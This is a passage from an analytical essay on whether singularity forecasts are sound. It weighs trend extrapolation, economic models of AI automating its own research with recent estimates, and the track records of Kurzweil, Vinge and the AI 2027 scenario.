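Popper distinguished laws, which describe what happens wherever certain conditions hold, from trends, which are only facts about a particular time and place. Water boils at a lower temperature where the air pressure is lower, and a physicist can use that law to predict what will happen on a mountain nobody has climbed. The growth of world population up to 1960 is a trend, and it lasted only as long as the conditions behind it, including high birth rates and falling child mortality. Popper himself used the example of population growth, and warned that a trend that had lasted hundreds or thousands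 of years might change within a decade. Von Foerster and his colleagues published their formula three years later, and the growth rate soon began to fall.

Popper accepted that a forecaster who can explain a trend can predict that it will continue as long as certain conditions last. He objected to treating a trend as if it would continue regardless of conditions, which he attributed to a failure to imagine that the conditions could change. For computing, they include physical room for improvement and buyers willing to pay for it. When a forecaster names these conditions, critics can check them.

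Extending a trend backward shows why its conditions matter, because we often have other evidence about the past. The population formula implies that there was a single human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Von Foerster and his colleagues accepted that the formula loses its meaning so far back. *Life Before Earth* (Sharov and Gordon 2013), however, defends a similar extrapolation. It reports that the complexity of genomes doubled about every 376 million years, and compares this growth to Moore's law. Extended backward, the line reaches a single unit of DNA 9.7 billion years ago, about 5 billion years before the Earth formed. The paper concludes that life began elsewhere and came to Earth later.

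Sharov and Gordon recognized that they had to show the rate was stable. They argue that evolution probably wasn't faster at the beginning, because the first organisms lacked the molecular machinery that later ones had. They also cite other biologists who think early evolution was unusually fast because there was little competition. The straightness of the line can't settle this, because all the organisms on it are much more complex than the ones in dispute. Similarly, a straight trend among existing machines can't settle whether the trend will hold for machines far more capable than any yet built.

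Popper's other argument starts from the premise that the course of history depends heavily on what people discover. If we could know now what we will first discover in twenty years, we would already have discovered it. So nobody can scientifically predict the parts of history that depend on future discoveries. Popper thought this applied to calculating machines as well as people, since no predictor can work out its own future results in advance.

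The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre developed the point with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and a companion asks what a wheel is. To explain, the first speaker has to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realizes that he has just invented the wheel himself, so nobody will invent it in the next ten years. MacIntyre concludes that predicting a radically new concept makes no sense, since the prediction has to contain the concept.

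### Forecasting performance without the design

A forecaster has a good reply to MacIntyre. The Stone Age prophet could have predicted, without describing a wheel, that within ten years four people would be able to move a stone that then took eight. That prediction is precise enough to test. Likewise, someone in 1950 could have extended a curve of calculations per dollar without any idea of an integrated circuit. Insurers similarly predict how many policyholders will die next year without knowing which ones.

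The reply also shows that some discoveries are more predictable than Popper's argument may suggest, because people often have the concept long before they have the device. Writers described flights to the Moon centuries before engineers built suitable rockets, and Good defined an ultraintelligent machine without knowing how to make one. Forecasters must still show that the expected performance will arrive, and Popper's first argument is more relevant to this than his second. Without a known design, they have to rely on the trend, which will continue only while the conditions it depends on last.

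Popper's argument from knowledge still applies to the consequences. The Stone Age forecaster might have been right about moving stones but would not have predicted clocks, mills or gearboxes, which all depend on wheels. A curve of computing power is even less useful for predicting ideas that nobody has had yet. So the argument counts against Kurzweil's detailed descriptions of life after 2045 but supports Vinge's view that we can't see past the creation of greater intelligence. Anyone who uses it to dismiss every singularity forecast has to explain why it doesn't make Vinge's version more plausible.

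### A test on 53 technologies

In "How predictable is technological progress?" (2016), the complex-systems physicist Doyne Farmer and the economist François Lafond tested how well forecasters can predict a technology's performance without knowing its design. They used past costs for 53 technologies, including chemicals, energy equipment and computer hardware.

They made forecasts from each year in the data, using only the few years before it. They estimated how fast the cost had been falling, extended that rate by up to 20 years, and compared the forecast with the actual cost. Across all the technologies, this gave them thousands of errors to study.

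Farmer and Lafond assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost follows a random walk with drift, which means that it falls by a constant average amount each year plus a random shock. The effects of these shocks last, so if a shortage makes solar panels more expensive this year, the model predicts the usual percentage fall from the new, higher price, with no extra fall to return to the old trend line. A forecaster should therefore start from the latest cost rather than from the trend line.

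In the simplest version of the model, the typical error of the forecast, also in logarithms, is

K × √(τ + τ²/m),

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The term τ reflects future shocks, which accumulate however much past data the forecaster has. The term τ²/m reflects mistakes about the trend itself, which matter more the further ahead the forecast goes. Farmer and Lafond also allowed for shocks in one year carrying over into the next, which makes the errors larger. With this correction, the errors for very different technologies followed nearly the same distribution.

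The table applies the simple formula to an imaginary technology whose cost falls by about 10 percent a year, with typical shocks of 15 percent and 30 years of data. These numbers are close to those for solar panels.

| Years ahead | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central forecast (cost now = 100) | 90 | 61 | 37 | 14 | 1.8 |
| 95 percent range | 67–122 | 30–123 | 13–108 | 2.5–74 | 0.1–31 |

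Farmer and Lafond expected solar modules to go on getting cheaper by about 10 percent a year. Their central forecast was a tenfold fall in cost after 23 years, with a 95 percent range of 11 to 65 years. Even after ten years, the cost might have been slightly higher than when the forecast was made. Prices have since fallen considerably faster than the central forecast, though still within the method's wide range.

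Forecasts from fast, steady trends are much more accurate. If a technology's cost falls by about 40 percent a year, with shocks of 25 percent, the central forecast reaches a millionfold fall after 28 years, with a range of 22 to 36 years. These figures are closer to those for computer chips, so if the pace of computing doesn't change, a forecaster can predict its cost decades ahead with useful accuracy. Across many technologies, past cost trends have been a fairly reliable guide, with errors of a known size. This record counts against a strict reading of Popper's claim that trends alone can't support scientific predictions.

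The amount of past data matters greatly. METR's series of time horizons covers only seven years. If time horizons behaved like costs in this model, uncertainty about the trend would account for almost three-quarters of the error variance in a forecast from 2026 to 2045, even if the trend never changed.

Farmer and Lafond's results also depend on which technologies they tested. They left out those in their database that showed no clear improvement, and people are more likely to have kept cost records for technologies that succeeded than for those that companies soon abandoned. A forecaster who picks a promising new technology today can't be sure it belongs in the same group. Most of the records also come from the twentieth century, when industrial economies were growing and spending more on research. The error ranges allow for ordinary shocks under such conditions, but not for a war that cuts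 off the supply of chips or governments deciding to halt the work.

The test covers costs, whereas Thorstad argues that defenders of the singularity have to show that intelligence will keep growing over many orders of magnitude. Cheaper computers may help to produce that growth, but Farmer and Lafond did not measure how much intelligence a given amount of computing produces. They also did not test hyperbolas. They assumed that each technology improves at a constant average rate, so their success supports forecasts of steady exponential progress, not of the accelerating growth that von Foerster and his colleagues fitted to population. An intelligence explosion would break that assumption because AI systems would speed up the research that improves them, and we can't tell from past costs whether this will happen.

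## Can a feedback mechanism support the forecast where a curve cannot?

Past costs can't show whether AI systems will speed up the research that improves them, but a causal argument might, and many defenders of the singularity rely on one. By Popper's standard, such an argument is better than a bare trend because it specifies the conditions under which growth should accelerate.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's missing premise

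Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, so an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. This conclusion goes further than his premise, because a machine that designs better than any engineer may still be unable to build anything much better than itself. Even if every machine does build a better successor, the improvements may shrink from one machine to the next.

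The philosopher David Chalmers supplied a premise to close this gap in "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010). His "proportionality thesis", as Thorstad reports it, is that whenever intelligence rises, the ability to design intelligent systems rises in proportion. If each AI system is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, the 73rd generation is about a thousand times as intelligent as the original designer. But if the gain shrinks by a tenth each time, from 10 percent to 9 and then 8.1, intelligence never exceeds 2.7 times its starting level.

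Even with proportionate gains, the growth rate rises only if each generation takes less time to build than the last. If every generation takes a year, 73 generations take 73 years, and the growth is merely exponential.

Chalmers defended the thesis briefly, observing that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed. Turing designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, while the thesis has to hold through a long series of improvements. He also notes that Chalmers switches between intelligence and design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer.

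On the first point, Thorstad cites the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI research. In "A History of First Step Fallacies" (2012), Dreyfus borrowed the term "first-step fallacy" from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. People commit this fallacy when they treat an early success as the first step toward a distant goal and assume that more steps of the same kind will get them there. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared AI researchers to someone who claims that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

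Some first steps do lead to the goal. The first liquid-fueled rocket rose about 12 meters in 1926, and rockets carried people to the moon 43 years later. But engineers in 1926 already had an equation for calculating a rocket's maximum speed from its fuel and exhaust, so they could work out what the remaining steps required. Those who saw the monkey's climb as progress toward the moon had no such equation. Defenders of an intelligence explosion therefore need a theory of how one improvement in AI affects the next.

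### When feedback makes growth accelerate

Economists have adapted a standard model of innovation for this purpose. Let S be the level of AI software, measured for example by how little computing it needs to reach a given result, and let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

growth rate of S = k × R^a / S^b,

where k is a constant. The exponent a describes how much extra research helps. It is below 1 if researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another's results. The exponent b describes how much harder further progress becomes as the software improves.

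When people do the research, R doesn't depend on S, so a fixed number of researchers makes slower and slower progress whenever b is above zero. If AI systems do all the research, R rises in proportion to S, because doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(a − b), and it rises over time only if a is greater than b.

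The table shows the borderline case and one case on each side of it. The constant is set so that the first doubling of S takes a year in each case.

| | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 10th | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 0.5 | 1 year | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | 16 days | 3.3 years |
| a = 0.5, b = 0.5 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| a = 0.5, b = 1 | 1 year | 1.4 years | 2 years | 2.8 years | 23 years | 75 years |

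In the top row, growth is hyperbolic, and the formula reaches infinity after 3.4 years. In the bottom row, AI systems also do all the research and improve themselves at every step, yet progress keeps slowing. So full automation of AI research does not by itself produce an explosion.

Researchers usually report the ratio a/b, which they call the returns to research. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill explain it in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025). If doubling the number of researchers eventually doubles the software's efficiency, the returns are 1, and if it quadruples the efficiency, the returns are 2. Growth accelerates when the returns exceed 1, but it may accelerate only slightly. For example, with a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the returns are 1.2, each doubling takes 93 percent as long as the one before, and ten doublings take about seven and a half years.

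### Thorstad's case against the growth

Thorstad doubts that any such growth will last. He first argues that defenders of the singularity hypothesis need strong evidence, not just a story in which it could happen, because the hypothesis requires intelligence to grow very fast through many orders of magnitude, which he considers improbable in advance. A reader of Riley Harris's summary of the paper asked what evidence short of the explosion itself would convince Thorstad. A measured value of a/b well above 1, over a wide range of software and with AI systems doing the research, would be a good start, but nobody has such a measurement.

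Thorstad's second reason is that ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easiest fish first. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 percent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems rather than the researchers.

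This shows that b is above zero, but growth in the model can still accelerate, as in the top row of the table, where b is 0.5. Another reader of Harris's summary made the same point about economic models, which can produce hyperbolic growth despite strong diminishing returns. A defender of the paper replied that it presented diminishing returns as one reason for doubt that advocates have to overcome, not as decisive.

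Thorstad's leading example, the eighteenfold fall in research productivity for chips, even counts against him here. Transistor counts rose about 3 million-fold over the same period, so a was roughly five times b. If research effort had grown in proportion to the number of transistors, progress would have accelerated rapidly. It didn't because the research was done by people, whose number grew only eighteenfold.

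The chip figures also matter to Thorstad's dispute with Bostrom. Bostrom derived his hyperbolic model by assuming that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant design effort, which amounts to setting b at zero. Thorstad is right that effort had risen a great deal, but correcting for this raises b to only about a fifth of a, which slows Bostrom's explosion without stopping it. Thorstad also needs the premise that much greater computing capacity produces only slightly better researchers.

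Thorstad argues for that premise separately. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modeling of oil reservoirs. He adds that the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown at the same rate, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent over that period, and he doubts that "33 million times more intelligent" means anything.

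How damaging the linear gains are depends on the units. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic. Each gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Thorstad challenged his opponents to supply a measure of performance that grows exponentially, and a year after his paper appeared METR published one, the time horizon. It grew about fourfold a year from 2019 to 2026. Training compute grew at about the same rate, and algorithms also became more efficient, perhaps threefold a year. On those figures, the horizon has grown roughly as the square root of training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. That is much faster than linear growth over time, but less than proportional to the growth in inputs.

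The model can include this by letting research effort grow only as S^e. Growth then accelerates when a × e is greater than b. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, growth stays exponential if e is 0.5 and slows if e is any lower. This is Thorstad's strongest objection, because a modest shortfall in e can cancel high returns to research.

His next reason is bottlenecks, the parts of a process that nobody can speed up. If nine-tenths of a process becomes a hundred times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes 1/(0.1 + 0.9/100), or about 9, times faster. Even if the nine-tenths took no time at all, the gain would be only tenfold, though that would still fit a decade of research into a year. One reader of Harris's summary also objected that researchers can often work around a shortage. If data run out, they can look for algorithms that need less data, or use computing power to produce more. Another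 pointed out that bottlenecks had not prevented superhuman chess programs. But people took several decades to build those, so the example is weak evidence of how fast AI systems could improve on their own.

Thorstad's remaining reason is physical. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories need materials, equipment and energy that take time to provide. This is a good reply to anyone who expects a sudden explosion in hardware, but many recent defenders expect a "software-only" explosion, in which AI systems find better ways to use existing chips. Algorithmic progress cut the training needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. There must be a limit to software progress too, but nobody knows how close it is.

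### Estimates of the returns to research

The most direct reply to Thorstad is to measure the returns to research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson did this in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on how fast software improved as research effort grew. They accept that software improvements become harder to find, but conclude that once AI systems automate the research, the feedback could be strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty.

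Later that year, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden gave a median estimate of 1.2 for the returns, within a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They put the probability that the feedback mechanism would work, with progress accelerating after AI had taken over the research, at only about 60 percent.

They also expected automation to cause an immediate jump, making software progress between 2 and 32 times faster than in 2020–2024, with a median of 8, before any further acceleration. At eight times the speed, even the slowing case in the table would complete its ten doublings in about nine years instead of 75. Change could therefore be very fast for a period even if the argument about a and b shows that progress would not accelerate after the jump.

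A reader on the forum LessWrong complained that half the inputs to one of the paper's estimates were guesses by five employees of AI companies, and that the paper didn't justify its figure for how much researchers working in parallel get in one another's way. He worried that people would mistake the formal presentation for evidence. His objection seems fair for the speed of the jump, which nobody has observed. There are data on the returns to research, but they come from a period when people did almost all the work. Ho and Whitfill, who compare estimates for several kinds of AI software, think historical data can't settle the matter and call for experiments.

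### Can thinking replace experiments?

The simple model also treats research as a single input. But AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, and a software-only explosion would multiply the amount of thinking without adding chips.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the economists Whitfill and Cheryl Wu asked how well thinking and computing can substitute for each other. They used the elasticity of substitution, the measure that Demirer and colleagues applied to programming. The table shows how much research effort rises when thinking increases and computing does not, assuming the two start with equal weight.

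| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times the thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6-fold | 330-fold |
| 1 | 3.2-fold | 32-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 2-fold |
| 0 | No change | No change |

If the elasticity is above 1, researchers can compensate for scarce computing by choosing and designing their experiments better, and the condition for acceleration is still that a is greater than b. If it is below 1, computing caps the research effort, and growth can explode only if b is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, since human researchers alone would then have been enough to produce an explosion.

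They estimated the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought so much more of it per employee that the estimated elasticity was 2.58, which would allow an explosion.

Then they changed one assumption. As AI models grow, an experiment on a model near the leading size needs more computing, so the number of such experiments a company can run may be what matters. The price of one experiment rose faster than wages, although computing got cheaper. Measured this way, the elasticity was −0.10. Their economic model does not allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

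So the same 27 observations support opposite conclusions, and Whitfill and Wu do not choose between them. The first version has better data, but adding model size to its equation changed the result, which should not have happened. The second relies heavily on a guess. Whitfill and Wu had one report that OpenAI's research computing in 2024 was a third of its training computing, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. A later estimate from Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI used about nine times as much computing on experiments as on final training runs that year. A constant error in the ratio would not affect their results, but a ratio that changed over the years would, and it could affect the second version badly.

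Researchers can also learn much from experiments on small models, and if AI systems got better at this, the bottleneck would ease. But some improvements work only at large scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress was about 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs and only 1.5-fold for small ones. If that difference is inherent in the algorithms, even brilliant AI researchers would discover methods that help only after someone builds more computers. Alternatively, the difference may exist because companies had large computers and looked for methods that suited them. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have looked for and found different methods.

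### AI in AI research, 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude had "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Despite the increase, the company found no sustained twofold acceleration in progress.

The two findings are compatible. If 26 percent of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to halve the total time to double the pace, and the share of work it leads does not measure how much time it saves.

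*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that greater participation by AI systems doesn't demonstrate sustained self-improvement, which requires each cycle to increase the capacity for the next. Better code for one component, for example, may not improve an AI system's general ability to do research. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a similar test, in which a system must help build a successor that either needs less work for the next improvement of similar size or gets a bigger improvement from the same resources, and this must continue from one system to the next. Rising output is not enough, because progress can accelerate for other reasons, such as more people working in parallel, even while each improvement takes more work.

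Better algorithms make AI models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and research effort produces better algorithms. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Most of them are academic economists, and the lead author works at METR. They ask whether AI systems could keep accelerating progress with no growth in the number of people or the supply of computing. For this to happen, the effects of each step on the next, multiplied together, must exceed 1.

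They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Judging from past data, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They put the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had each roughly tripled every year. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a gain of 4.5 points doubles research effort, or about 15 percent per point. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7.

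To see how close AI companies are to this, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025, which scored 16 points lower. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI sped up programmers. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, well below the threshold, which would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

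The fourfold figure is probably too high. It comes from a survey of Anthropic's own employees, and a METR survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. The fourfold figure also covers only people's work, while much of the cost of research is computing. Correcting for both would lower the 9 percent further.

Averaging over the whole period, on the other hand, can understate the recent effect. If the entire fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those points brought a gain of about 19 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect has been growing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

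The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. It depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and the paper lists several published figures for that rate. The next table gives the threshold for four of these figures, still assuming that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 3.5-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort needed per point | 18 percent | 15 percent | 13 percent | 7 percent |

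With the highest figure, 9 percent a point is enough, and the loop is already sustaining itself. But research effort may now be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by AI systems writing code internally had risen 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing faster and progress is the same, returns are lower, which raises the threshold again. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation rough, and it establishes little more than that the answer is close enough to depend on numbers only the companies have.

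Other evidence from 2026 shows where AI helps. Anthropic compared Claude with its human researchers on decisions about what to do next in AI research. Models released in 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview 64 percent of the time. The result bears on "taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing, which skeptics have often expected to remain unique to humans. The amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, though Demirer and colleagues' results show that merged code may be a poor measure of finished work. According to the companies' own reports on their models, AI systems generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to optimize a piece of software but rarely solved complicated debugging problems.

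That unevenness could produce a spurt of growth that then stops. Suppose training an AI model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing at all, training would still need half as much as before, so the gain would stop at a factor of two. Progress would resume when AI learned to improve the other process. AI systems are likely to make the quickest progress on tasks whose results computers can easily check, such as making a program run faster. Testing whether a new design for a whole AI model is better takes longer and costs more.

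AI systems might also become extremely good at improving algorithms but not at much else, which Cunningham and colleagues call a narrow acceleration. A chart of algorithmic efficiency would then show an explosion while medicine, construction and government changed at an ordinary pace. They think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration, but that a narrow system might discover a way of learning that made it competent in other fields too. Political opposition could slow either kind of acceleration. Local protests contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

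### What forecasters still have to extrapolate

Replacing a curve with a mechanism reduces extrapolation but doesn't remove it, because the numbers in the mechanism come from past data. Most estimates of the returns to research describe people improving AI software over a decade or so. Anyone who forecasts an explosion assumes that the same values will hold when AI systems do the work and when software is thousands of times better. If the best methods run out before then, b rises, and a loop that began by accelerating will slow down. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that their own condition can be met at one time and not later.

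The link between capability and computing, 4.5 points per doubling, is also a line fitted to past models. The calculation treats an increase in algorithmic efficiency as equivalent to an increase in computing, which Gundlach's results give reason to doubt.

Putting a date on the forecast requires a further extrapolation, because the mechanism doesn't specify when AI systems will be able to take over the research. Exame, a Brazilian magazine, reported in September 2026 on a paper in which more than twenty researchers cited tentative extrapolations that AI might automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without people. Both forecasts concern what AI will be able to do, not whether progress will accelerate. In a survey METR ran in August 2025,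 experts gave a median probability of 20 percent that the pace of growth in effective computing (chips and algorithms together) would triple by 2029, and forecasters with good track records gave 8 percent.

Cunningham and colleagues think the most important task is to measure the strength of the loop repeatedly and extrapolate when it will pass 1. That curve would be better than Kurzweil's because passing 1 has a definite consequence. So far they have one rough average, covering early 2025 to mid-2026, and a trend requires at least two measurements.

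## How have the forecasters and their critics fared?

Kurzweil's date for the singularity is almost two decades away, but many smaller forecasts have come due, and so have some objections to them. To score both sides by the same rules, we need to know what each person claimed, by what date, who judged the result, and how the judge treated vague words such as "common". Critics have an advantage because few of them commit to dates. The roboticist Rodney Brooks is an exception. In January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and spaceflight, some running to 2050, and a year later he began grading them annually in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks 2019).

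### Kurzweil's 86 percent

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described life in 2009, 2019 and later years. In January 2010 he claimed that 102 of his 108 predictions for 2009 were right. The science journalist John Rennie reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* that the 102 included 13 that Kurzweil expected to come true within a few years. By October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book. He marked 115 as correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups make up 86 percent.

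Later accounts present that figure more favorably. Kurzweil told Fortune (2017) that 86 percent of the predictions were correct and 78 percent "exactly to the year". AI for Good, a United Nations site, quotes him as saying that 86 percent were correct to the year, although by his own count 12 of those predictions had not come true by the end of 2009.

Kurzweil's score also depends on generous readings of his predictions. He had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and marked this correct because people wore iPods on their blouses and could buy a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He got close to a dozen by counting the printer on the desk, and expected multi-core processors to supply the rest. But when a critic said that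 displays projecting images into the eye had not arrived, Kurzweil replied that he had never said they would be common. Rennie objects that Kurzweil complains when others read his predictions narrowly, but then defends himself with their exact wording.

Kurzweil has a better defense of his supercomputer prediction, which came true late. He had forecast a machine capable of 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009, and a critic called this "laughably wrong". The fastest machine at the end of 2010 was nearly eight times slower than that. But a factor of eight is only three doublings, and IBM delivered a machine with the predicted speed, at peak, in 2012. The forecast, made ten years ahead, was off by about three years.

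Kurzweil also argues that critics should compare his errors with their own. He has bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a computer will pass the Turing test, by convincing judges that it is human, before the end of 2029. In a film Kurzweil made, an AI system fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kapor wins the money, and Kurzweil asks whose vision of the future was right. The answer would clearly be Kurzweil's if Kapor had said that the test would take centuries, but that figure comes from Kurzweil. Kapor bet only that no computer would pass by the end of 2029.

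Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, report a more independent check. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, had divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. Nine volunteers judged statements in random order, making 531 judgments on a five-point scale from true to false. Armstrong's instructions, printed in his *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), allowed the predictions two extra years to come true, until the end of 2011. The volunteers had to ask whether someone who believed the statement in 1999 could have profited from it. They gave ambiguous wording no benefit of the doubt, but did not mark down obvious predictions.

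The first group of volunteers judged the statements true 146 times and weakly true 82 times, 43 percent in total. (The paper's total is 42 percent because it is a sum of rounded figures.) They chose false or weakly false 46 percent of the time and could not decide 11 percent of the time. A second group of volunteers, on the site Youtopia, judged 30 percent true and 57 percent false to some degree. Armstrong and colleagues give that result less weight because the Youtopia volunteers picked which statements to judge and could see one another's answers.

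They consider 42 percent impressive because many of the predictions were specific, such as the one that people would combine idle computers on the internet into virtual supercomputers. But nobody knows how well an informed reader in 1999 would have done. A commenter on Armstrong's results remembered reading the book in high school and marking in the margins which predictions he agreed with. A few dozen copies marked this way would have given Armstrong a baseline for comparison.

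The score also depends on how assessors divide the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that cars would use intelligent roads for long-distance travel, while most local roads would remain conventional. One volunteer treated this as two predictions and marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil got a point for the claim about local roads.

The programmer Dan Luu was harsher, finding only 7 percent of the Kurzweil predictions listed on Wikipedia correct. He gave two other futurists, the physicist Michio Kaku and Patrick Dixon, 3 and 10 percent. The economist Bryan Caplan got 100 percent, mainly by betting against other people's rash predictions. People who predict that little will happen tend to score well on this measure, so it is a poor way to compare forecasters with critics.

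Armstrong repeated his exercise with 105 of Kurzweil's statements about 2019. This time 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgments. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that they found 12 percent true, 12 percent weakly true, 15 percent weakly false and 52 percent false.

| Judge | Statements | Right or nearly right | Wrong or nearly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 about 2009 | 94% | 3% |
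| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 about 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 about 2009 | 43% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 about 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list, various dates | 7% | – |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 about 2019 | 24% | 67% |

(The rest were partly correct or undecided.)

Many of Kurzweil's failed predictions for 2019 concerned virtual reality. He expected phone calls to include three-dimensional images so convincing that a person could not tell whether someone was in the room. He correctly predicted that privacy would remain a political issue and that an underclass would still exist. A few of his failed predictions came true soon afterward for reasons he had not foreseen. He had expected most teaching and most meetings to take place remotely, which happened for a while in 2020 because of the pandemic.

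### Vinge's window and *AI 2027*

Vinge's forecast that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030 has not yet been proved wrong. Earlier in his 1993 paper, he had written that it would happen within thirty years. He acknowledged a complaint that AI enthusiasts had already been saying this for thirty years, so he added fixed dates to keep his deadline from moving.

The singularity Vinge forecast did not happen before 2005, and his range of dates runs to the end of 2030. The looser version of his forecast, "within thirty years", expired in 2023 without a machine that surpassed people in general. Vinge gave no test for the event and no probability that it would fall within his dates. By late 2026, AI systems could solve mathematical problems that defeat most mathematicians, but Anthropic's Claude still needed human supervision in the quarter of the company's AI research that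 it led. If the evidence is similarly mixed in 2030, fair-minded judges could disagree about whether Vinge was right. His range also spans 25 years, which makes it easier to hit. Armstrong and colleagues found that forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive varied widely, and that experts agreed with one another no more than amateurs did.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is much easier to check. It describes almost month by month how AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Its lead author, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median date of 2028 at the time, so even he thought the scenario somewhat fast.

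In February 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland graded their predictions for 2025. They estimated that the quantities they had forecast were growing at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. For instance, they had expected AI systems to solve 85 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming, by the middle of 2025, but the best solved about 75 percent. They judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

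At 65 percent of the predicted pace, the 32 months from publication to the end of 2027 would stretch to 49, ending in May 2029. This calculation assumes that the ratio stays the same, but the scenario depends on progress speeding up once AI systems do the research, and the grades for 2025 are weak evidence about that. The authors graded their own predictions, as Kurzweil did his, but they acknowledged that progress had been slower than they predicted, and they did so after ten months, when readers could still use the correction.

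### As fast as speech by 2020

Nordmann named a date when he mocked a forecast about brain-computer interfaces, so we can check his objection too. He wrote that people could send a computer 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a minute, or five letters, by 2006. Enthusiasts concluded that such interfaces would be as fast as speech by 2020.

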